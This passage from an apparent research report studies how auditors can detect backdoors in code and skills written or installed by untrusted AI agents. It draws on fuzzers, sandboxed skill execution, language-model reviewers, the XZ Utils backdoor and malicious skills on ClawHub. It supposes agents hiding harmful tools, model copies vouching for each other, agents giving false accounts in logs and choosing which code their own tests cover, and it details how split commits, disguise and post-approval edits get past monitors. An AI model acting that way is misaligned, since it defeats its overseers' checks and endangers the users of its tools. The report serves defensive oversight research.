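When π is small, lowering the false-alarm rate f helps much more than raising the detection rate d. The share of Lily's alarms that are real would rise only from 4.3 to 4.8 per cent if it caught every backdoor, but to 8.3 per cent if it halved its false alarms.

Whether 4 per cent is good enough depends on how long each alarm takes to check. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that engineers at the technology company Tencent spent an average of 10 to 20 minutes inspecting each alarm from tools that analyse code without running it. Lily would give about 22 false alarms for each real one, so at that pace reviewers would spend four to seven hours checking alarms for each backdoor they found. That seems a small amount of work for widely used software, especially as Lily's reports are so short. It may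 be harder to keep reviewers attentive when 22 of every 23 alarms are false.

An alarm on a release is more likely to be real than an alarm on a commit. If a release contains a hundred commits, each with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of adding a backdoor, about 1 per cent of releases are harmful. With Lily's release figures, about 16 per cent of alarms would then be real.

Nobody knows π, the share of commits that are harmful, for an untrusted agent. If it were 1 in 100, about 82 per cent of Lily's alarms on commits would be real. The right response to an alarm therefore depends on how much reason there already is to suspect the author. If the chance that a commit is harmful starts at 1 in 10,000, the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 100,000, provided that any backdoor resembles those in the test.

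### Backdoors spread over several commits

In the 2021 attack on PHP, a programming language used for websites, one commit inserted a backdoor, a second removed it and a third restored it. Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on this sequence. It caught each insertion in 80 per cent of runs and raised no false alarm on the removal. If the two detections were independent, Lily would catch at least one insertion 96 per cent of the time.

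However, this doesn't measure how well a function can be detected when it is assembled from individually harmless parts. In the PHP sequence, each insertion contained the whole backdoor, so Lily had two opportunities to find a complete one. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that an assembled backdoor would usually still produce an unusual profile at some stage, but they didn't test one.

The argument is plausible for parts that are combined into one program, because Lily runs the finished program. It is much weaker for the office helpers that leaked a password together. The settings reader, the scheduler and the uploader are separate programs, and each would keep making its usual system calls. Lily would have to run all three as one system, with a harness that fills the log folder and then starts the uploader. Even then, the uploader normally sends the log folder to the outside firm, so the profile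 might not change, and an auditor would need to follow the password itself.

A baseline drawn from past versions can also be contaminated by harmful behaviour, which then looks normal in later versions. Lily has a hardened mode that discards doubtful inputs from the inherited set. This protects the baseline but also removes some legitimate behaviour from it, and false alarms rise to 2.5 per cent for commits and 18 per cent for releases. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest using the hardened mode on a random sample of changes. This seems a sensible compromise, because harmful changes are so rare that even a small rise in the false-alarm rate adds many false alarms for each real detection.

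### What a fuzzer leaves unseen

Lily can flag code only if the tests run it. Across 337 commits that changed code, the tests covered an average of about 32 per cent of the reachable changed lines, ranging from very little in some commits to all of them in others. Low coverage usually occurred because the harness never called the changed part of the program, and newer harnesses covered most of these commits almost completely.

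The 90 per cent detection rate therefore applies to backdoors in code that a harness can run, as all the planted ones evidently were. If a backdoor were equally likely to be anywhere in the changed code and the tests ran only 32 per cent of it, the detection rate would be nearer 30 per cent. An agent's scripts will often have no harness. If the agent writes one, it chooses which parts of its own code to test, so an auditor should review the harness separately or have someone else write it.

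Lily can also miss wrong results. If the office agent's payroll script added a small amount to one employee's salary, it would still read the same files and write to the same table, so its profile would not change. Lily would also miss the script's original fault, the copy in the shared folder, because the script makes that copy on every run as part of its normal behaviour. Lily cannot check a skill written in prose, because there is no program to run.

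Lily also assumes that the previous version was clean. For code that already exists, Kokkonis and colleagues recommend their earlier tool, Rosa, which needs neither a previous version nor the source code. Rosa first fuzzes the program briefly to collect typical inputs. Then it fuzzes for much longer and compares each new input with the typical input that most resembles it. For instance, all wrong passwords should have similar effects in a login program. If one wrong password starts a shell, the program will make different system calls than it does for the others, and Rosa reports that password.

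The first phase has to be short enough that the fuzzer is unlikely to trigger the backdoor while it collects the typical inputs. Kokkonis and colleagues ran ten eight-hour campaigns for each of 17 backdoors and found that Rosa could detect all of them, in an hour and a half on average. A person had to check about seven suspicious behaviours per program. Stringer, an older tool that searches compiled code for suspicious text, was faster but found only four backdoors and gave 44 times as many false positives.

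Rosa is too slow and raises too many false alarms to run after every commit, but an auditor who takes over an unreviewed library could run it once and then use Lily for later changes. If Rosa's test figures held for a library of two hundred programs, that one run would take 1,600 hours of fuzzing and leave about 1,400 behaviours to check. Small scripts would probably need less.

### Running a skill in a sandbox

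A skill written in prose does nothing until a model reads it, so a test has to include an agent. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, which gives the skill to an agent in a sandbox and tracks what happens to sensitive data.

The sandbox contains no real secrets. If the agent or one of the skill's scripts opens a sensitive file, such as a private key, the file system returns a unique marker instead of the contents. If the model then writes that marker into a message or a command, SkillDetonate can trace the information to the file it came from. SkillDetonate also monitors system calls to track data outside the model. Once a process has read marked data, SkillDetonate treats every file the process writes as marked, even if the process has compressed or encrypted the data. If the skill creates new instruction files while it runs, SkillDetonate has the agent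 follow those as well.

SkillDetonate applies two rules to this record. The first is that marked data may go to an outside address only if that address is on an approved list. This is Denning's check on information flow, applied while the agent works instead of to the source code. The second is that a skill may write only to approved folders and may not install or run programs from untrusted sources. This rule would catch the office agent's conversion script even on Monday, when the price list was public, if the auditor hadn't approved the shared folder.

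SkillDetonate detected an average of 96.7 per cent of the harmful skills in a synthetic set, or 94.8 per cent when the researchers included a further variant of each skill. It detected 87.3 per cent of 622 real harmful skills, which the researchers chose from 703 because their harmful effects could be reproduced in a single Linux sandbox.

Tracking sensitive data mainly reduced false alarms. Without it, the detection rate was nearly the same, at 95.8 per cent, but false alarms rose from 2 to 16 per cent. Many harmless skills read a sensitive file or use the network, and only the tracking shows whether data passed from the file to the network.

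The 2 per cent false-alarm rate is based on only three false alarms among 150 harmless test skills, all synthetic. Real skills are more varied and might set off false alarms more often. Even at 2 per cent, if 1 skill in 10,000 were harmful, only about one alarm in 200 would be real. SkillDetonate would be much more useful for a collection where harmful skills were common.

Most of the real skills that SkillDetonate missed contained a harmful instruction that the agent read but didn't follow, so SkillDetonate had no harmful behavior to detect in the sandbox. Another agent, or the same agent on another day, might follow the instruction. A pass therefore applies only to the agent and model tested, as does any verdict on a text skill. Other harmful skills did nothing because they relied on an outside server or account that the sandbox didn't provide.

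Ji and colleagues also tested a scanner from the network company Cisco, which searches a skill's files without running them. The scanner caught 98.6 per cent of real harmful skills in their original form, compared with 87.6 per cent for SkillDetonate. On synthetic harmful skills, it caught 64 per cent, compared with SkillDetonate's 98 per cent. Disguising the harmful content sharply reduced the scanner's detection rate but barely changed SkillDetonate's. The scanner took 21 seconds per skill, and SkillDetonate took about 153. Ji and colleagues recommend scanning as a quick first filter and running the skill as the main check, which fits these results.

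### Language models as reviewers

A language model might find things that Lily can't, because it can read both code and prose, needs no harness, and can assess whether a result is right. Results in published tests are mixed.

The software company Quesma tested whether models could find backdoors planted in compiled programs (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, 2026). Quesma added backdoors to open-source servers, compiled the servers, and removed the names that would help a reader. An agent then examined each program with reverse-engineering tools, which translate machine code into something closer to source code. In most tasks, the agent had to give the location of the function containing the backdoor to pass. A skilled person could have found these backdoors fairly easily.

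The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 49 per cent of these tasks. On clean programs, the models reported a problem that didn't exist 28 per cent of the time. Quesma's results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, shows that this false-alarm rate varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49 per cent of the backdoors, with a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent, while a version of GPT-5.2 found 46 per cent with no false alarms. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so the false-alarm rate of zero is based on a small number of clean programs. All these models are from February 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

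In one of the failures, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function but misjudged it. The researchers had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a network server, to make it run any command contained in a certain kind of network message. The model recognized that the function ran a shell command, but treated this as part of the server's normal script handling and didn't check where the command came from.

Newer models often fail in a similar way on ordinary mistakes. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewing agents built on eight current models, using 265 real changes that had accidentally introduced a vulnerability into programs such as the Firefox browser. The agents had the full codebase but no hint of the flaw. They got credit only if they explained the cause, and a general warning about the right line wasn't enough.

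The agents found between 32.5 and 78.1 per cent of the flaws, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol found the most. All eight missed the same 23 flaws. In 68 per cent of the misses, the agent had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw, but had described the wrong problem. A looser marking scheme would have counted these as successes. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) also distinguishes between rejecting a change and identifying what is wrong with it, in the context of security reviews. The distinction matters when an untrusted agent wrote the change and will rewrite it if it is rejected. If the reviewer has named the wrong problem, the agent can fix that one and leave the real flaw in place.

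Yang and colleagues also gave the agents repaired versions of the same changes. The agents often wrote nearly the same report as before, naming the same function and the same type of flaw. The model that graded the reports also checked whether the flaw was still in the code and never found that it was, so the result doesn't show whether the agents noticed the repair. It also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because a report that matches no known flaw may still describe a real one. A specialized security tool from OpenAI lowered the detection rate by 8.3 points compared with the same model in its ordinary coding agent, mostly because the tool more often reported nothing. One from Anthropic raised the rate by 7.7 points, but it cost more and produced more reports to read.

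Nobody planted the flaws in this test, so the results may not apply to backdoors. A backdoor may contain something conspicuous, such as a command unrelated to the program's purpose, but its author may also make it look like an ordinary mistake. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) describes an industry meeting on software supply chains where practitioners said that it was very hard to judge intent from a single commit, and that a reviewer might need to look at the contributor's past work and the effects of the change.

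The monitoring company Datadog uses a language model to review changes to its own code, of which there are nearly 10,000 a week. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report that an early version raised false alarms on more than 10 per cent of harmless changes, which would be about a thousand a week. They report that the rate fell to 0.03 per cent, or about three a week, after six months of work on better instructions, better test data and rules for known harmless patterns. They also report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on harmful and harmless changes, of more than 93.5 per cent, which implies that the system caught at least 87 per cent of the harmful changes in the test.

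If 1 change in 10,000 were harmful, more than a fifth of the alarms from a reviewer with those rates would be correct, a much higher share than Lily's. But Datadog sells this system, and the test set had only hundreds of changes. One false alarm in a set that size would give a false-alarm rate above 0.03 per cent, so the set is too small to establish that figure.

A later version screens every change with a cheap model, then sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger model. The stronger model can look up the author's history, inspect related files and check whether someone quietly reversed an earlier commit. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that this second stage reduced false alarms on 690 test changes from 17 to none. Even if all 690 changes had been harmless, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.4 per cent.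 Some were harmful, so the uncertainty is greater. The system detected 95.5 per cent of the known malicious packages it was tested on.

In principle, a second check works well against the base-rate problem. About 4 per cent of Lily's alarms on commits are real. If an independent reviewer confirmed 90 per cent of the real alarms and only 2 per cent of the false ones, about two thirds of the confirmed alarms would be real. However, the two checks together would catch 81 per cent of the backdoors instead of 90. The gain will be smaller if both checks tend to make mistakes on the same code.

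*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested how well language-model reviewers detect harmful functions spread over several changes. Splitting alone changed detection rates by at most five percentage points, which suggests that these reviewers were often close to the break-even rate worked out earlier. Detection rates were 16 to 22 per cent when reviewers read a long series of changes together, compared with 50 to 60 per cent when they read each change separately. This result does not support the idea that cumulative review is better simply because the model sees more of the history.

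Datadog's engineers had a related problem, because very large changes made the model's verdicts worse. Lamb and colleagues solved it by splitting each change into pieces, judging each piece separately and rejecting the whole change if any piece looked malicious. This works when a single piece shows the harm, but it would not help with the three office helpers, where a reviewer has to connect what one tool prints with what another sends. Lily avoids the length problem by running the finished program, however many commits went into it.

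## Cases of hidden code in trusted software projects

Researchers planted most of the backdoors in these tests, so the results don't show how harmful code gets past people who know and rely on its author. The best evidence on that comes from cases involving human programmers. Open-source projects keep public records of their changes, and in a few cases investigators have traced hidden code back to the day someone added it.

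### How a stranger became a maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression programs that many Linux systems use. Lasse Collin, its unpaid maintainer, decided which changes went in. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch (a proposed change) on 29 October 2021. More patches followed, including one for a problem with reproducible builds, and they look fine even in retrospect.

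In April 2022, a Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Tan's work was waiting too long. In June, Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Two weeks later, a Dennis Ens said he was sorry to hear about Collin's health and suggested that he hand over part of the project. Many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented the people behind them to pressure Collin.

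By the end of June Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer, and by the end of December Tan could commit changes directly to the repository. A co-maintainer can add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In March 2023 Tan changed the settings of Google's free fuzzing service so that its bug reports on XZ went to Tan.

The harmful files arrived on 23 February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first patch.

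### What reviewers could see

The backdoor's two main parts were in different places. Most of the code was in the repository, hidden in a folder of test data inside binary files, which people can't read as text. A note in that folder, written before Tan got involved, said that people had made many of the files by hand and that there was no better source than the files themselves. A reviewer could see new files arrive but had no practical way to tell what was in them.

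Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, observed that no test in that release used the files. Collin's review notes for Tukaani, the project that publishes XZ Utils, explain that the test script automatically picks up files in the folder, so a reviewer would not have taken the lack of a new test as a clue.

The other part was only in the release package, the archive of source code that a project publishes for each version. Tan made and signed the packages for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, and both contained an altered build file that was not in the repository, so someone who read every commit would not have seen it. The file's presence wasn't suspicious, because release packages often include build files that the repository lacks.

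Before an earlier release, 5.4.5, Collin noticed that Tan's package had the wrong file permissions. The likely cause was a mistyped command, but Tan wouldn't admit to that. Collin built his own package, compared the two, found no other difference and let the release go ahead. If he had made the same comparison for 5.6.0, he would probably have found the altered build file.

The attack also relied on a speed improvement from June 2023 that could have been innocent by itself. Another unknown contributor, Hans Jansen, submitted it, Collin reworked it and Tan merged it. A change in February 2024 added a stray full stop to a build file, which disabled one of the program's security restrictions. The records list Collin as its committer, so he may have read the change and missed the full stop.

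### A half-second delay

Freund found the backdoor because remote logins on his Debian systems were using too much processor time. A refused login attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He was not a security researcher, and at first he thought only Debian's copy of XZ was affected. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release of XZ 5.6.0.

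Others had seen some of the symptoms earlier, when Red Hat's distributions started getting the same memory errors on 4 March. Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March and replaced the test files the next day, saying that the originals came from random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. The new files actually contained a repaired backdoor. The investigators were relying on an explanation from the person who had caused the errors, so an auditor should have someone other than a tool's author decide when a warning is resolved.

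Freund's timing was also lucky, because the affected versions had reached mostly pre-release Linux distributions, and Tan and Jansen were asking Ubuntu and Debian to adopt the newer version.

### The clean-up

Debian went back to an older version of XZ and rebuilt the machines that compile its software. Arch Linux began building XZ from the repository instead of the release package, and the Haiku operating system made a similar change. Building from the repository avoids harmful code that was added only to the release package, but it doesn't protect against harmful files in the repository itself.

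Collin reread Tan's commits from December 2022 onwards and published his notes on 29 May 2024, along with clean releases. He judged most of the commits to be fine, sometimes after a small correction. He also checked five earlier releases that Tan had packaged and found nothing malicious. In Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), he explains that purging the malicious files from the repository's history would have meant dropping eight commits. An auditor who reviewed Tan's record at the end of 2023 would have found a productive contributor and very little reason for concern.

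The name and time on a commit are weak evidence of where it came from unless someone has verified them independently. Some of Tan's commits had an unexpected time zone, which people took as a clue to the attacker's location. Colomar (2024) examined these commits and concluded that the clue was misleading. Collin gives ordinary explanations, for example that Tan had sometimes committed work in Collin's name with his permission.

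Rereading one person's commits also doesn't show that the code around them is safe. The XZ Utils (2025) release notes describe a security flaw that was introduced in a test version before 5.4 and was still there a year after the attack. A second flaw, fixed in March 2026 (XZ Utils, 2026), had been present since version 5.0.0, long before Tan arrived. It was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. One of the commits that Collin reread had added an overflow check to the same function, and he reasonably judged that change to be good. Finding the older flaw would have required checking the whole function, which is a small-scale form of cumulative review.

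### Breached servers and altered packages

In three earlier cases, attackers broke into servers without first gaining anyone's trust. As Kokkonis and colleagues recount, attackers broke into the PHP project's Git server in 2021 and added malicious commits, which the project caught before any official release. In 2010 and 2011, attackers broke into the servers that distributed the file-server programs ProFTPD and vsFTPd and replaced the official packages with altered ones, which stayed available for several days.

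These backdoors are easier to deal with in principle. If the repository is clean, comparing it with the package reveals the change, and a signature can expose a package that the real maintainer didn't make. The XZ signature was genuine because the attacker was the maintainer. Lily caught all three of the older backdoors in tests, but the XZ backdoor was active only when the login software used the library, so fuzzing XZ alone would probably have missed it.

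Hidden code could get into an agent's library from outsiders or from the agent itself. Access controls and signatures can keep outsiders from changing saved tools, but an agent that is allowed to save tools will pass those checks whatever it writes.

### Rereading 435 Linux commits

The best figures on how much work it takes to audit a contributor's whole history come from the University of Minnesota case. In August 2020, researchers there sent deliberately flawed patches to Linux kernel developers under false names to study whether reviewers would notice. *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021), written on behalf of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, describes what happened.

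Reviewers rejected three of the study's four patches, two within about seven hours and the third after six days. They accepted the fourth, but it was correct, because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. Mason and colleagues conclude that the review process worked as intended. Three rejections are weak evidence for that, since reviewers who caught only half of such patches would still catch all three one time in eight.

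In April 2021, after seven months of silence, the university sent more poor-quality patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suspected another experiment. He asked developers to stop accepting the university's work and began re-reviewing everything they had already accepted. He was apparently mistaken. University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) maintains that the new patches and all those from before the study were an honest effort.

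The re-review produced these results:

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| In need of removal or repair | 39 |
| Faulty, but already repaired or removed | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Faulty, removed at the author's request | 1 |

The 39 include the study's one correct patch, which the maintainers removed because of the false name. Ordinary maintenance had therefore missed 38 faults and already caught 25. In total, about 15 per cent of the commits were faulty, although the university says its researchers sent them in good faith. An auditor who finds faults in an untrusted agent's past work therefore can't treat them as evidence of bad intent without knowing how often honest work has similar faults. Nobody gave other contributors' commits the same scrutiny, so it isn't clear whether 15 per cent is high.

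The board published its results 15 days after the re-review began. In *Char/misc driver fixes for 5.13-rc3* (2021), the maintainer Kroah-Hartman thanks more than 80 developers for helping with the review and repairs. The reviewers also had to work out which commits to read, because some of the university's researchers had used other email addresses. The board missed one address, belonging to a visiting student, which the university supplied. None of that student's four patches had gone into the kernel.

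Most of the umn.edu commits fixed real bugs, which would have come back if every commit had been removed. Removing them all would have been quicker, though, and some readers argued for it in the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN. The final set of changes had seven plain removals and 31 removals followed by a correct fix (Kroah-Hartman, 2021, *"Revert and fix properly" patch series based on umn.edu re-review*). A company that stops trusting an agent would face the same choice with the agent's library, especially if other tools have come to depend on the suspect ones.

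### Cases that nobody discovered

These cases all became known because somebody noticed the harmful code or confessed to writing it. One reader of the LWN article commented that a bad actor who didn't publish a paper about the attack would probably never be spotted. Kokkonis and colleagues credit luck and manual inspection for stopping the known attacks on widely used projects.

This makes the known cases a biased sample. The XZ backdoor, for example, might not have been found if Tan's code had been half a second faster. Suppose half of all backdoors cause a visible symptom, and people discover 80 per cent of those but only 5 per cent of the rest. About 94 per cent of the known backdoors would then have had a symptom, and someone who studied only those would conclude that hidden code nearly always causes one.

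The known cases can prove that some kinds of failure happen, such as a package that doesn't match its repository, but they can't show how common hidden code is or how long it usually survives. The Linux study avoids this problem because the researchers knew which patches they had meant to be bad, but it had only four such patches, and one turned out to be correct.

### Where AI agents differ from human contributors

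The most obvious difference is the number of changes, which mostly makes the auditor's job harder. The Linux re-review covered about five commits per participating developer. If an untrusted agent had written Datadog's nearly 10,000 changes from one week, re-reviewing them at the Linux pace would take almost 2,000 people two weeks. Full-time reviewers would be faster, since the kernel developers had other work at the same time, but most of the checking would still have to be automatic.

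Reading a random sample takes less work but easily misses a rare harmful change. If 8 commits in 1,000 are harmful, a sample of 50 has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them, and the reviewer must still recognize it as harmful.

Agents also work much faster. Tan spent more than two years doing useful work before the attack, which probably deters many people. An agent could build an equally long record of commits within days, so a long run of good commits should earn it less trust than it would earn a person. A tool the agent saves can be in use minutes later, whereas the XZ backdoor had not reached most users after five weeks. An auditor can restore some of that delay by keeping new tools away from sensitive work for a set period. This only helps if someone uses or tests the tools in the meantime, as Freund was doing when he noticed the slow logins.

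It's also easier to say no to an agent than to a human contributor. Collin writes that he accepted some changes he thought useless because Tan kept insisting on them. He also didn't ask Tan to redo one flawed set of packages, because it didn't seem worth it. An overseer can tell an agent to rewrite a tool ten times without offending anyone, but someone still has to review the result, and Mason and colleagues describe reviewers' time as the scarcest resource in the kernel community.

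Many agents are copies of a single model, so an auditor shouldn't count their approvals of each other's tools as separate opinions. Those approvals could give a false impression of agreement, as in the XZ case, where Kumar, Ens and Jansen appeared to be independent people who happened to agree with Tan. If one copy turns out to be untrustworthy, the auditor also has reason to suspect everything the other copies wrote. When the kernel maintainers extended their distrust from a few researchers to a whole university, they affected many people who had done nothing wrong. Extending distrust makes more sense for copies with identical weights, but it greatly increases the amount of work to re-review.

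On the other hand, an auditor can run experiments on copies of an AI agent, which is impossible with a person. If an agent hides something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 tools, having copies write 3,000 tools gives a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful tool. This assumes that the agent behaves in the experiment as it does at work, and that the auditor recognizes the harmful tool.

The auditor's biggest advantage is probably the logs, because a company that runs an agent can record every command, file and message. Collin and Tan did much of their work in private conversations that outsiders can't read, and nobody recorded what Tan did on the computer that made the release packages. With a full log, investigators could have seen Tan alter the build file and searched for every other file changed in the same session.

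Logs can still mislead if the auditor relies on the agent's own account of its actions, which could be as false as Tan's story about random data. Logs must also be kept where the agent cannot reach them and stay available for as long as its tools are in use. Within a day of Freund's announcement, GitHub had disabled the XZ repository, and the links to evidence in his message stopped working. Patrakov (2024) had to repost the links, pointing them to a copy that someone else had kept.

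## What has been observed in deployed agents and public skill registries

A company can log everything its own agent does, but most public evidence about agents in ordinary use comes from skills that people have published. Much of that evidence concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and ClawHub, the public registry where they share skills for it. A downloaded skill sits in the same library as the scripts the agent wrote and can do the same damage.

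### How many published skills are malicious

In early 2026 the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. An OpenClaw bot helped with the audit, and a researcher checked every finding. Koi judged 341 of the skills (12 per cent) malicious. Most of these tricked people into installing programs that steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Two hid a backdoor about 180 lines into otherwise working code that ran whenever someone used the skill normally. By 16 February ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

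Other counts gave much lower shares. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from several marketplaces. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two sites that index public code repositories and, according to *SKILLLITE* (2026), confirmed 157 as malicious from their behaviour. The security company ESET examined about 900,000 skills and called more than 3,000 malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

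| Who counted | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, mid-February | over 10,700 | 824 | about 8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| ESET | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.3% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

A single campaign could account for much of the gap. Koi attributed 335 of the first 341 malicious skills it found to one campaign. Excluding those leaves 6 malicious skills out of 2,522, or 0.24 per cent, close to the figures in the bottom two rows. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, with 677 from one account. Publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. The share of malicious skills on ClawHub therefore depended mostly on how many skills a few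 attackers uploaded.

The total of 1,184 is also higher than the 824 that Koi reported eleven days later, perhaps because one count included skills that ClawHub had already removed. Totals and percentages from different dates are also hard to reconcile. *SKILLLITE* cites a figure of over 800 malicious skills as roughly 20 per cent of ClawHub, but 800 would have been less than 8 per cent of the registry in mid-February. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an estimate of about 17 per cent from Bitdefender's analysis of OpenClaw's first few weeks.

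Analysts also differ on what to count. Snyk (2026) announced what appears to be the same study under a headline of 1,467 malicious payloads, although it confirmed only 76. ESET called about 25,000 more skills suspicious. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that ClawHub's own signals marked more than 30 per cent of its skills as suspicious or malicious. Such labels include many harmless skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reviewed 620 skills that its tool had flagged and confirmed 400 as malicious. Many of the others merely contained risky-looking commands.

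Most of these counts come from companies that sell security products, so they have a reason to prefer high numbers. Koi, for example, introduced its own skill scanner in the post that announced its findings. The lowest share in the table comes from an academic study, but that study covered different registries, so the lower share doesn't show that the companies exaggerated.

*How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) draws on 35,878 skills that people or registries had submitted to VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus scanners. Any share of malicious skills in that collection would therefore describe the submissions and not a particular registry.

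An auditor needs to know the true share of skills that are malicious to judge how likely an alarm is to be real. At the detection and false-alarm rates SkillDetonate achieved in tests, about 86 per cent of its alarms would be real if 12 per cent of skills were malicious. At ESET's share, only about 13 per cent of alarms would be real.

These figures describe skills that outsiders published for other people's agents to install, so they don't measure how often agents save something harmful of their own. They are most useful for deciding how carefully to check code that an agent wants to bring in.

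### Skills that turned malicious after approval

A campaign in the summer of 2026 shows how quickly a correct approval can go out of date. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel:

- On 2 July, an attacker copied Paperclip, a legitimate project that comes with a set of skills, under a nearly identical name.
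- On 5 July, the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, still identical to the originals. One already showed 2,264 installs.
- On 6 July, the attacker added malicious code to the surrounding repository but left the skills alone.
- On 11 July, the attacker added a harmful setup document in seven places among the skills. They were eighth on the registry's list of trending skills that day.
- On 2 August, Vercel and GitHub removed the skills, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

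A reviewer could have read the skills on 5 July and correctly approved them, but that approval would have been wrong six days later. Approval therefore has to apply only to the exact content reviewed and expire when that content changes. A registry or a company can do this with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that in practice changes whenever the contents do. According to PCQuest's *AI agent skills are quietly becoming a major security risk*, ClawHub computes a hash of each skill package and looks up the earlier scan result for that hash. A changed package has a new hash, so it needs a new scan.

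The hash has to cover every file in the skill, because the attacker added a supporting document. Incremental review could have worked well here, since a reviewer would only have had to read the one change that introduced the harmful instructions. The skills' reputation should not have carried over to the changed version, because people had been installing something different.

The same rule suits an agent's own library. When the office agent edits its conversion script to fix the dates, the old approval should lapse, and the script should not be used on payroll files until someone has checked the new version. If the agent edits its tools every day, these checks will cause many delays.

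A hash of a skill also doesn't cover code that the skill downloads when it runs. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes skills on ClawHub that often looked clean but told the agent to fetch and run a program from elsewhere. Whoever controls that program can replace it at any time without changing the skill. An auditor could refuse such skills or require the download to match its own fixed hash.

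Zenity's most quoted figure, more than 1.7 million installs, is the sum of the registry's install counts for a whole family of skills, several of which refer to each other. Individual skills showed nearly 300,000 installs, so if people usually installed the family together, there may have been closer to 300,000 installations, some of them repeats by the same person or by automated systems. The registry counts installs rather than users, and Zenity says it doesn't know how many people the campaign affected. Install counts are also easy to fake, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers on ClawHub inflated theirs.

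The same attacker published two packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Other people identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the harmful skills stayed up for 22 days. One attacker is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that people were watching PyPI, the older registry, much more closely.

Taking a skill off a registry doesn't remove it from the agents that already have it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users had to delete their copies themselves. A company that withdraws approval from a tool therefore needs a record of every agent that holds a copy.

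### What the registries' scanners miss

ClawHub began scanning every skill in February 2026. According to The Decoder, the system approves skills it rates as harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills every day.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) examined how well such scans work. ClawHub's listings show results from a language model, a static-analysis tool and VirusTotal. These results disagreed for 23,702 (38 per cent) of the 61,990 skills that all three covered.

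To find out which scanners were right, two reviewers read 180 skills without seeing the scan results. After discussing their differences, they decided that 69 deserved a closer look. Of the three scanners, the one that flagged the fewest such skills caught an estimated 22 per cent of them, and the one that flagged the most caught an estimated 61 per cent. A majority vote of the three wasn't a reliable substitute for human judgement either.

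The reviewers flagged any definite concern, including risks to privacy or money. A skill can raise such a concern without being malicious, so these rates don't mean that the scanners missed up to 78 per cent of malware. The reviewers also sampled only from the 276 skills whose current files exactly matched an archived copy, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

Other studies confirm that clearly malicious skills get past the scanners. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously unreported ones on three registries that claim to check their skills. Unit 42 found five that ClawHub had not blocked, in an analysis covering February to May 2026.

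Another campaign had put the same malware in 487 public repositories by 26 November, according to a count by the company AIR Security, reported in ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*. Many were copies of well-known skills that mostly did what users expected. One infected skill was still in a public directory after passing three automatic checks. Twenty of the repositories belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen, so checking that code came from a trusted account would not have been enough.

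Because these are only the cases that somebody found, they don't show what share of malicious skills the scanners miss.

### More changes than people review

People could in principle read what the scanners can't judge. ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days, and 63 per cent of the skills listed in June dated from March and April, or about 680 new skills a day in those two months. Tencent's engineers needed 10 to 20 minutes to check an alarm. At that rate, reading every new skill once would have taken 14 to 28 people working eight hours every day. A large company could afford that many reviewers, but it is a lot for a free registry, and the estimate leaves out updates to existing skills.

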